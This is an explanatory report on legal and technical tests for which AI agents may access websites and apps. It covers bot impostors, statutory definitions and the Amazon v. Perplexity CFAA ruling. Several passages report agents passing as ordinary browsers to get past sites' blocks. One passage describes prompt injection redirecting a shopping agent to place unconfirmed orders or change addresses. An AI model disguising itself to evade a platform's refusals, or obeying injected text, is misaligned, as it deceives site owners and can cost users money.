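# Legal and technical tests for which AI agents qualify for access

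## What access is at stake and who would claim it falsely

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal set by a person or organisation, such as booking a ride or filling a shopping cart. To do this, it has to use websites and apps that belong to others, whose owners have spent years building defences against automated visitors, many of which copy pages in bulk or try out stolen passwords. Some platforms (websites, apps or operating systems that decide whether to let an agent in) now make exceptions for agents, and some lawmakers want to require them. Every exception needs a test of which software qualifies, because otherwise the software that the defences were built to stop could get in by calling itself an agent.

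### One grocery order

A person can hold down the power button on an Android phone and ask Gemini, Google's assistant, to reorder groceries. That person is the user, and Google, which makes and runs the agent, is the provider. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) introduced the feature in February for a few phone models in the United States and Korea. Google's model turns the request into a plan, sometimes after prompting the user for details. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the agent then opens the grocery app in a virtual phone that runs in the background of the real one, reads the screen and taps through the app to fill the cart. At a sign-in page, a payment form or the final order button, it may stop and prompt the user to take over. The shop receives an order from its own app, on the customer's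 phone and under the customer's account, and nothing in the order necessarily shows that software filled the cart.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's computer. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, where a model chooses the next click, and carries out the instructions that come back. Because the clicks are made on the user's computer, the shop sees a customer's machine. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

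Meta's agent, Muse, uses its own browser inside a cloud machine, so the shop sees a visitor from a data centre. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of Muse's requests in one sample came from cloud and similar infrastructure. A shop can also build a connection that lets an agent work without a browser. Digital Watch Observatory's *Instacart deepens partnership with OpenAI for real-time AI shopping* describes one such arrangement from December 2025, in which the user links an Instacart account to ChatGPT, ChatGPT assembles a cart from nearby shops, and the user pays inside the chat. The shop then at least knows that an agent is at work, because it built the connection.

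### The privileges

An agent may need four different privileges to finish the order, and a platform can grant one without the others.

An agent that browses from a data centre first needs to get past bot blocks. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that relays the site's pages and filters its visitors. The filter can use a visitor's network address, the technical traces its browser leaves, its behaviour over time, and the name it declares in its user-agent string, a line of text that any program can set to anything. OpenAI's ChatGPT cloud browser cryptographically signs each request so that a site can check where the request came from, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives site owners the settings for letting it through.

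Acting inside a logged-in account is worth more. An account holds past orders, saved addresses and often a stored card, and software inside it can change them as well as read them. Getting past the bot block does not give an agent this access. At launch, OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, whatever a site's settings allowed. Muse goes further than that. In the sample that Pogorelec described, 8.9% of its requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, carts, payment pages and forms. Forms made up about four fifths of those requests.

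The third privilege is paying, which agents have rarely done so far. Microsoft Clarity, in *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026), found a purchase in 10,251 of roughly 5.1 million agent sessions on shopping sites between 18 and 30 November, or about 0.2%. Even in those sessions, a person may have completed the transaction. Rijo (2026), discussing earlier Clarity data in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, asked whether a site owner can tell if the agent or a person made the purchase.

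The broadest privilege is control of other apps. The permission Gemini needs for the grocery order lets it read and operate what other apps display. Google narrows this by limiting the feature to selected apps and running them in a separate window. Without such limits, software with this permission could see and do nearly anything the user could, including in a banking or messaging app.

Lawmakers have started to turn some of these privileges into entitlements. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft, would guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026). Only a "custodial user agent" would qualify. Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) explains this as software that a user has expressly authorised, within set limits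 and with a way to revoke the authorisation. A European Union decision of July 2026 opens Android's most sensitive features to assistants that hold a certificate.

### Who would claim them falsely

The simplest false claimant is a program that uses a known agent's name, which takes one line of text. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, counted 16.4 million requests in early 2026 that falsely carried the name of Meta's crawler, and 7.9 million that falsely carried ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for a person. Some of this traffic is hostile. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million requests from programs posing as AI crawlers to look for credentials and other private files, and Markovic (2026), in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*, describes attackers doing the same under the names of OpenAI,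 Anthropic and Google. At one online marketplace, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, 414,210 visits under an AI agent's identity were really credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords stolen elsewhere.

The share of traffic under a given name that is fake varies widely by site. Across DataDome's network, the worst case was PerplexityBot, at nearly 2.4% of requests. *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (Forrester, 2026) reports the share in its title for one brand-new website. Both figures can be true because hardly anyone sends an assistant to an unknown site, while scanners go everywhere.

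The operator of a scraper, a program that copies data from sites in bulk for the operator's own purposes, can pass it off as a personal assistant by claiming that a person asked for each page. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested the same pages under different names and recorded which names the sites refused. Among 2,047 sites outside the most popular ten thousand, about a fifth refused the crawlers that collect training data for AI models, while only 8 to 11% refused the agents that fetch a page for a person. A scraper's operator could therefore roughly halve the refusals by claiming to have a user. It is hard to know how many operators do this, because a scraper that spreads its requests thinly enough looks like many assistants, each serving one person.

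Malware on the user's own device inherits the shop account the user has signed in to, the home network address, and a phone or laptop that the shop has seen before. It may lack permission to read and operate other apps, but if the operating system grants that permission to assistants, the malware could get it by passing for an assistant. People already install fake AI tools willingly. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026) cites 1,258 public analyses from ANY.RUN, a company that runs suspicious files in isolated test machines, with links to campaigns that imitate popular AI tools to deliver malware and steal credentials. The number of victims could be much larger or smaller than this count of analyses.

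An attacker can also take over a genuine agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in a page or message that makes the agent follow someone other than its user. Google's examples of the possible harm, an order that the user never confirmed or a changed delivery address, closely fit the grocery case. Every identity check a platform could run would still pass, because the software is what it appears to be, the provider is real, and the user did authorise the agent.

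### Two errors, and who pays for them

A test can admit the wrong software or refuse the right software, and a platform that adjusts its test to reduce one error will usually make more of the other.

Wrong admissions are easy to make because genuine agents are still rare. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, analysed 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending on 28 November. Agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of them and bots 44%. The count leaves out simpler bots because it covers only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive. Cloudflare, which counts every page fetch, puts bots above 60%. Packer's sample comes from a few dozen customers of a bot-detection service, who probably have more bots than most, but the small agent share fits better-known data from Microsoft Clarity. On the busiest day of the Thanksgiving weekend,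 Clarity counted 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human ones across 979 shopping sites. That is fewer than one agent session per thousand human ones, even though Clarity chose these sites because they had the most agent traffic.

By Packer's shares, 440 of every 1,000 visitors are bots and 2 are agents. If every bot tried to pass as an agent and the test wrongly admitted one in a hundred, four or five bots would enter alongside the two agents, so most of the admitted "agents" would be false. To keep the false ones in the minority, the test would have to admit fewer than one bot in 220. Most bots do not try to pass as agents, but more will as agent access becomes more valuable.

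When a site admits an impostor, the account holder loses money or data, the site bears fraud losses and server costs, and the provider whose name the impostor borrowed loses some trust. When a genuine agent goes wrong, contract terms can decide in advance who is liable for some of the losses. Google, for example, tells Gemini's users that they are responsible for its actions, including unexpected purchases. Many sites have no working test for agents. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reported that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors through.

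Wrong refusals are harder to detect. On 4,705 popular sites, Chen and colleagues compared a program that identified itself as Chrome with the same program under other names. 21% of sites refused the program when it called itself ChatGPT-User, and 0.5% did when it called itself Firefox, another browser. They then asked Anthropic's real page-fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it retrieved 77% of them.

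Strictly speaking, the sites were right to turn the researchers away, because the researchers were not OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures show how much access depends on being able to prove a name. Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring oneself has little downside for companies with their own published addresses and a large one for everyone else, including people who build agents on open frameworks. In one of their controls, though, only 5.7% of sites refused a bot with an unfamiliar name, so a small developer may do better using a new name than borrowing a famous one. Among sites behind Akamai, the figure was 32%.

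A wrong refusal mostly harms the user, who gets a poorer answer or no groceries, often without learning why. The small provider loses a customer, and the shop loses a sale it never knew about. A platform with its own assistant may even benefit from refusing a rival's, so the party that runs the test does not always have a reason to run it well.

Refusals also encourage the opposite error by giving an honest provider a reason to let its agent pass for a person. In the same study, 61% of the refusals a program met under an AI name disappeared when it called itself Chrome. Pogorelec's report on the marketplace attack also describes a real agent that passed for a desktop browser. Any agent that does so avoids the site's rules for agents.

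### Five questions

Any test can settle one or more of five questions about the software. Later sections cover these questions one by one.

1. What is this software? It may or may not be an AI agent within the meaning of a law or a platform's rules, and it may or may not be the unaltered program that its provider released. Legal definitions bear on this, as do certification by an assessor and attestation, a signed statement by a device or its maker about what is running on it.
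2. Who runs it? Signed requests can tie a visit to a provider, and a public register can tie that provider to a company that an authority is able to find and penalise.
3. For whom does it act? A delegation credential, a checkable record that a user authorised the agent, would separate an assistant with a customer from a scraper without one.
4. What may it do? Permission to reorder groceries need not include permission to change the delivery address or open another app.
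5. How does it behave? This is the only one of the five that a platform can keep asking after it has let the software in.

An impostor fails the second question as soon as a platform demands proof. A scraper from a real, registered company would pass the second but fail the third. Malware is harder to catch because it works from a device and an account that belong to the user, and the first question may be the only one that exposes it before it acts. An agent under someone else's control can pass the first three without forgery. Tight limits on what it may do would contain the damage, and its behaviour may be the only sign of a problem.

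## How statutes define automated systems

Several statutes define automated systems, and courts have worked with some of these definitions for years. A platform might start with one to determine what a piece of software is, but legislatures wrote nearly all of them to remove doubt about contracts or to decide who owes a duty. Software does not gain access to anything by meeting a definition written for either purpose, and the wording reflects that.

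### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the 1990s it was unclear whether a contract could fail because a computer had accepted it while nobody was watching. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, settled the question. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

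UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool that someone uses independently, "without review or action by an individual", to start an action or to respond, fully or partly, to electronic records or to another party's performance. The drafters' example is an online bookshop whose system takes and confirms an order without an employee reviewing it. They described such a program as a tool and said the person who uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and expected that courts might read the definition to cover them.

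The main consequence of being an electronic agent is that it can form contracts under section 14. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or looked at the terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. Ordinary contract law governs everything else, including what the terms mean and what happens after a mistake. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically.

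Congress copied the definition into the E-SIGN Act of 2000, the federal counterpart, with one addition. In the U.S. Code, the program must work without review or action by an individual "at the time of the action or response". The added words matter if, for example, a user tells an agent in the morning to buy shoes if the price drops, and the agent buys them at noon. Under the UETA wording, someone could argue that the user's instruction was itself an "action by an individual", so the purchase was not independent. Under the federal wording, only review or action at the time of the purchase counts. UETA probably has the same meaning, since its comments describe a program that runs without further attention once a party has activated it.

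The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer definition in July 2024 as part of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. UNCITRAL (2025) defines an "automated system" as "a computer system that is capable of carrying out actions" and specifies that it can do so "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", the definition still covers a system that a person supervises but does not have to. It also covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones. The commission deliberately avoided the terms "artificial intelligence", "autonomous" and "decision" because it did not want to suggest that a machine has a will of its own. Its guide mentions shopping bots and screen-scraping bots, which read data off a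 displayed page, among the software that already forms contracts with websites.

Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew or should have known this. If a grocery agent orders four hundred tins of tomatoes for a household that normally buys two, the order is still the user's, but a shop that could see the mistake may be unable to enforce it.

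UETA's definition depends on how someone uses a program on a given occasion, while UNCITRAL's depends on what the system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

### Artificial intelligence

Definitions of artificial intelligence serve a different purpose, to mark out a technology for research funding or regulation. The federal definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates government research. It covers a "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". Read alone, that might include a thermostat. A second sentence narrows the definition by describing AI systems as using inputs to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and "use model inference to formulate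 options for information or action".

Lawmakers have often reused the federal wording. The Mississippi Legislature sent the governor *House Bill 1723* (2026), whose stated purpose is to define the term "artificial intelligence", and the bill uses that wording.

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system built to work with some degree of autonomy, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and it must infer from its input how to produce outputs. Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions all count as outputs, provided they can affect a physical or virtual environment.

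The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Nearly all software is machine-based, adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may", and objectives can be implicit. The autonomy element excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, so a program that needs a person to enter its input but generates the output itself has enough autonomy.

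The remaining element is inference, which the Commission treats as indispensable. A system infers if its makers built it with machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts encoded. It does not infer if it only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission's examples of software outside the definition include a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet, a sales dashboard and a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature.

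The Commission draws the boundary oddly in places. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which applied rules collected from doctors, as AI systems, but not a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula. It also excludes linear regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a line to data, even though the method can infer in a narrow sense. It treats long-established use as a sign that a technique is only "basic data processing". The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

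California adopted a similar definition in 2024. Eighteen months after the definition took effect, it appeared in thirteen sections of the state's codes, according to *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of a bill on agents by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Definitions written for one statute often end up in statutes with quite different purposes.

### Accounts and ticket queues

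California's 2018 bot law defines a "bot" as "an automated online account" in which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person", but it doesn't define the software behind the account. According to the law firm Taft, the law forbids using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Someone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law works well enough for a fake shopper posting praise for a product, but it offers little guidance on a program that never posts anything.

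Congress did not define a bot in the operative text of the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The act forbids any person to circumvent a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. It exempts research into security flaws.

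So a broker who runs a script and a broker who hires students to buy under false names are in much the same legal position, if both of them defeat the ticket seller's controls. No court has to decide whether the script was a bot. But the rule could also catch a fan's own assistant. If the ticket seller puts a puzzle in front of the queue to keep software out, and the assistant solves it, the fan may have broken the law while buying two tickets at the posted price. (Whether the assistant has also unlawfully "accessed" the site under the CFAA, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, is a separate dispute.)

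A statute that prohibits conduct is easier to draft than one that defines automated systems, but it is less useful to a platform deciding which systems to admit, because the conduct happens after admission.

### Attempts to define an agent

*The State of State AI* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of American state legislation, listed uncertainty about definitions as a core challenge and agentic AI as an emerging question. The most developed attempt since then to define "AI agent" in law seems to be California's Senate Bill 1106, introduced in February 2026. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the legislature that the bill would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI.

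The June 2026 version covered "stochastic artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose output involves chance. To qualify, a system had to be able to pursue multistep goals by splitting or delegating tasks, act on things outside itself (for example by running code, making purchases or logging in to accounts), and reach beyond its own network or command environment.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this definition "neither simple nor broad". It argued that businesses should not have to work through technical questions about a system's design to learn whether a law applies to them, and that a definition tied to today's designs would soon be out of date. It preferred to define a system by what it does. The Center for AI and Digital Policy added that an agency would have to establish how stochastic a system was before it could enforce the law, and that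 a system able to act on outside services would escape the law if it lacked one of the three abilities.

The author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, supplied a replacement definition. It covers an AI system that can work towards "multistep or abstract goals" by splitting them up on its own or delegating them, adjusts its behaviour "based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can "act in the world". The examples of acting end with "operating outside its own", apparently missing a noun. The definition excludes a system that only answers direct prompts and can neither send traffic out to a network nor run commands on a computer.

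The replacement went into the bill on 2 July, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August, according to GovBuddy's legislative tracker *SB 1106* (2026). The session closed on 31 August, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Other countries do not seem to be ahead, since Forkast's trade-press explainer *What is agent compliance* reports that no country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026.

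### Five programs

The table shows how these definitions would apply to ordinary software if a platform used them to decide access. Each entry assumes the simplest form of the program.

- The AI shopping assistant uses a model to choose its steps and buys groceries for a person.
- The price scraper follows a fixed script through shop pages and copies the prices, without logging in.
- The screen reader speaks the text on a blind person's screen and presses the button that the person selects.
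- The password manager recognises a site's address and fills in the saved login.
- The banking trojan, a malicious app posing as a harmless one, waits for the victim to open a banking app and then taps through a transfer by itself, following its maker's script.

| Definition | AI shopping assistant | Price scraper | Screen reader | Password autofill | Banking trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Electronic agent" (UETA, E-SIGN) | In: acts without review of each step | In: runs by itself | Mostly out: the user directs each step | In if it fills forms unprompted; out if the user picks the login | In: taps with nobody reviewing |
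| "Automated system" (UNCITRAL) | In: can act without a person | In: can act without a person | Out: acts on the user's command | Doubtful: filling a login is rarely a step in a contract | In: can act without a person |
| "AI system" (EU AI Act) | In: a trained model works out the steps | Out: fixed rules | Out: fixed rules | Out: fixed rules | Out: fixed rules |
| "Artificial intelligence" (15 U.S.C. 9401) | In: uses model inference | Out: no model | Out: no model | Out: no model | Out: no model |
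| "Bot" (California, 2018) | Usually out: a person does much of what happens in the account | Out: no account | Out: a person acts | Out: a person acts | Usually out: works in the victim's account |
| "Agentic AI" (SB 1106, not enacted) | In: plans tasks and acts | Out: not AI | Out: not AI | Out: not AI | Out: not AI |

The contract definitions depend on whether a person is involved, so they cover any software that runs unattended. A scraper or a trojan fits them better than the shopping assistant, which may stop before payment and wait for its user. A single setting can determine whether the password manager qualifies. UETA's wording is broad enough that it could arguably cover even a screen reader that announces incoming messages unprompted.

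The AI definitions depend on how the software works, and only the shopping assistant meets them. But changing one component can change which programs qualify. Some screen readers now use an AI model to describe pictures, and that feature probably makes them AI systems under the EU definition. A scraper that uses a model to find the price on an unfamiliar page would also qualify, as would a trojan that uses one to find the "transfer" button after the bank redesigns its app. If the model also planned the steps, the trojan would fit SB 1106's definition fairly well, and that definition does not depend on whether the user wanted the transfer.

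The bot law covers almost none of these programs, because most of them work inside a person's account or without any account. An AI assistant with its own account on a shopping site could count as a bot, as could a scraper that registers accounts to collect prices behind a login.

Most platforms that wanted to admit software working for users would presumably allow the assistant, the screen reader and the autofill, and block the trojan. No row of the table produces that result. Platforms would differ about the scraper, since it may be collecting prices for a rival or for one household.

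### When a privilege depends on the definition

The odd results do little harm in the settings for which legislatures wrote these definitions. UETA treats an electronic agent as the tool of whoever uses it and leaves other law to decide whose act a record is. Calling the trojan an electronic agent therefore makes it the criminal's tool and leaves the victim no worse off. The model law likewise attributes the transfer to the person who uses the system to make it, unless the bank and its customer have agreed on a different rule. Consumer law may limit such agreements.

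The breadth of the EU definition also has mild effects because the Act's duties attach to narrower groups within it, such as high-risk systems. The European Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. A company whose product meets the definition in Article 3(1) usually still has to check whether the product belongs to one of those groups.

People also have a reason to avoid a definition that imposes duties. In the SB 1106 debate, the worry was that a developer might escape by arguing that its product was not stochastic enough, and a broad definition makes that argument harder. When a definition grants a privilege, people have a reason to meet it, so a broad one helps impostors. If a statute ordered shops to admit every "electronic agent" in UETA's sense, a scraper's operator would qualify without changing any code, and so would the maker of the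 trojan.

Adding the word "AI" would not fix this, since an impostor can easily add a model to its program and a simple tool that serves its user may not have one. For example, a person might write a short script to reorder the same groceries every Friday. The script has its user's permission, uses their account and buys what they want. It contains only rules that a person wrote, so it falls outside the EU definition, the federal one and SB 1106. A shop that admitted only AI would refuse this script but admit a trojan that calls a model to find a button.

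The requirement might deter the cheapest scrapers, because running a model on every page costs money. Lawmakers might also want to reserve the privilege for AI assistants because large platforms have an incentive to block them. But neither reason helps a platform that cannot see whether a visitor uses a model. The Friday script and an AI assistant doing the same errand could send the same clicks. The EU definition depends largely on how developers built the system, and a website does not receive that information with a request, so it would have to trust the visitor's own account or an assessor's.

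Definitions that depend on the absence of a person cause a further problem. SB 1106 covered software that acts "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". That makes sense in a law that imposes duties, because such software carries more risk, but as a condition of access the same words would favour less careful agents. An assistant that asks the user to confirm each purchase would have a weaker claim to be agentic than a rival that does not. The word "necessary" in UNCITRAL's definition avoids the worst of this problem, because a system that could run alone still qualifies when someone supervises it.

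UETA's focus on how software is used also works poorly for deciding access. A platform has to decide before a purchase happens, when it can't yet know whether a person will review it. The platform could examine the software's capabilities in advance, but a test based on capability would cover far too much, since almost any program that can fill in a form could do it with nobody present.

### Leaving the filtering to other conditions

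A definition need not separate good software from bad if other conditions in the same law do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a version of this argument, saying that legislators can more easily narrow a broad term, by adding something like "covered AI system" for a particular statute, than widen a narrow one after new products appear. On this view, it is not a problem that the definition of an electronic agent includes trojans.

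Senator Warner's discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), borrows the federal definition of artificial intelligence for other provisions, but its "custodial user agent" can be any "software-based agent" with the user's express authorisation, whether or not it uses AI. The Friday script could qualify, but the ordinary scraper and the trojan would not, because no user has authorised them. The EU's July 2026 decision on Android instead uses a certificate to determine which software is a "qualified AI assistant".

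This is probably the right way to draft the definition. It covers the Friday script and avoids arguments about whether a form-filling tool infers or merely follows rules. It also lets a legislature add rules like those in the BOTS Act, so that an agent with a valid claim to enter still may not get around a purchase limit.

A statute can also name types of software, though this is a weaker approach. California's definition of an "automated decision system", which it uses for an inventory of high-risk systems in state agencies, excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software and identity and access management tools. This works tolerably in a law that imposes duties, because an agency can inspect a product to see whether it is really a spam filter. It would work less well in a law that grants access, because impostors would start by claiming to be one of the named types.

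The reply depends entirely on the conditions, and a condition filters agents only if the platform can check it. "Expressly authorised" describes something that happened between a user and a piece of software, usually out of the platform's sight. If a victim installs a trojan disguised as a free AI assistant and grants every permission it requests, the result looks very like authorisation. A court would presumably hold that consent obtained by such a trick does not count, but the phone records the same tap on "Allow" that it would record for a genuine assistant.

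## Whether the agent or its user is the one accessing a site

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether a user's authorisation is enough when the platform objects. Some of Perplexity's customers want its Comet browser to shop on Amazon for them, and Amazon has told Perplexity to keep it out. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which are anti-hacking laws that apply to a person who accesses a computer without permission. The case therefore came to depend on who was accessing Amazon's computers when a customer sent Comet there.

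### From the complaint to the appeal

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI feature, the Assistant. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the browser on the user's computer fetches each page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions, and never contact Amazon's servers. If the user is logged in to Amazon, all of this happens inside the user's account.

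SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents to its site about a year before it sued, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. According to a summary of the complaint by HaystackID, an electronic evidence company, Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. Amazon alleged that Comet used Google Chrome's user-agent string, which made the agent look like a customer with an ordinary browser. It sued on 4 November. In the complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied with a blog post called "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

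Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco indicated that she found the question close. On 9 March 2026 she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party while a case is pending. She saw strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Chesney paused the order for a week, and Perplexity appealed on 10 March. Two appeals judges then suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

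On 4 August a unanimous panel of three judges vacated the injunction and returned the case to Chesney. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion.

### Why the court chose the user

To win its CFAA claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel ruled only on access.

The panel first considered the connections between the machines, quoting EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The brief explains that only the browser communicates with a website's server, and that the Assistant analyses pages the browser has already displayed. The panel then asked whether Perplexity might still be accessing Amazon through the Assistant.

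The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel read the word to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one accessing the computer. At the June hearing, according to Stockopedia, a financial information site, Judge John Hinderaker had asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel didn't have to answer that question because it classed the Assistant as a tool.

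That left either Perplexity or the user as the one accessing the site. "Whoever" in the statute includes companies, so calling the Assistant a tool does not settle which of them used it to gain access. The panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that describes access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, the panel wrote, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The panel treated the user as the one who enters them, with the Assistant's help.

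The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute against liability. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law and its words mean the same thing in both kinds of case. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and the panel thought Congress probably did not mean to expose shoppers to criminal liability.

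The panel's least developed step is from *Van Buren* to the conclusion that the user is the one accessing the site, because it said little about why a company that sends the instructions is not also entering. A banking trojan can work in much the same way as Comet. It sends the victim's screen to a criminal's server, which sends back the next tap, and the server never contacts the bank. Nobody would say the victim was accessing the bank with the trojan's help. The victim asked for nothing, whereas Comet's user gave the Assistant a task, so the ruling has to rest on the user's direction as well as on which machine makes the connection. The panel did note that the Assistant relies on the user's direction, but a bank or a shop cannot see whether anyone gave it.

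The panel discussed the Californian claim more briefly, although the CDAFA is arguably broader because it also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed. That wording might fit a company whose servers issue the instructions better than "enters" does. The panel accepted that the Californian definition of access may be wider, but said that the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access, and reached the same conclusion.

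### The earlier cases

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to be sent within Facebook to its users' friends. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) states the resulting rule that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users voluntarily shared their credentials. Perplexity's conduct seems to fit this rule closely, since its customers consented to the access, Amazon refused it, and Perplexity continued.

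The panel answered that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed access without discussing it and had analysed authorisation instead. It said the cases differed "in several respects" but spelled out only this one, and it conceded that the earlier opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The distinction is fairly thin, but a court has more room to depart from something it once assumed than from something it decided. The panel did not change the rule about revocation, so a site's owner can still use a letter to shut out a provider that accesses the site itself.

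Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal district court in California. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users as they browsed normally, and passed the data on to BrandTotal. The judge found that the extension was not "proactively" accessing Facebook's servers and, citing lenity, declined to impose liability. The panel did not think BrandTotal matched this case either, because the Assistant "appears to do more than passive data collection". Comet falls between the two precedents because it moves around the site, as Power's software did, but the user's browser makes the connection, as in BrandTotal's case. Ropes & Gray thinks that connection decided the appeal.

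In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court also held that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The panel did not need this part of the decision. A customer who logs in to their own Amazon account and lets an agent look around is using a part of the site that Amazon opened to them, so a CFAA claim against that customer would probably be hard to win, though the panel did not rule on that question.

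### A browser on the user's machine and a browser in the cloud

The outcome could easily be different for an agent that doesn't run on the user's device. Meta's Muse, for example, browses from a machine in the cloud, and the user's device only passes on the request and shows the result.

The main fact in Perplexity's favour is then missing, and *Power Ventures* looks like a much closer precedent, because the provider's machine contacts the shop, the provider holds some means of using the customer's login, and the shop has refused access. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords, because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing its contents.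 That may well protect customers, but how carefully a third party stores the login probably matters little under *Power Ventures*.

*Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the third-party site. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, also describes greater risk for agents that do not work through the user's computer.

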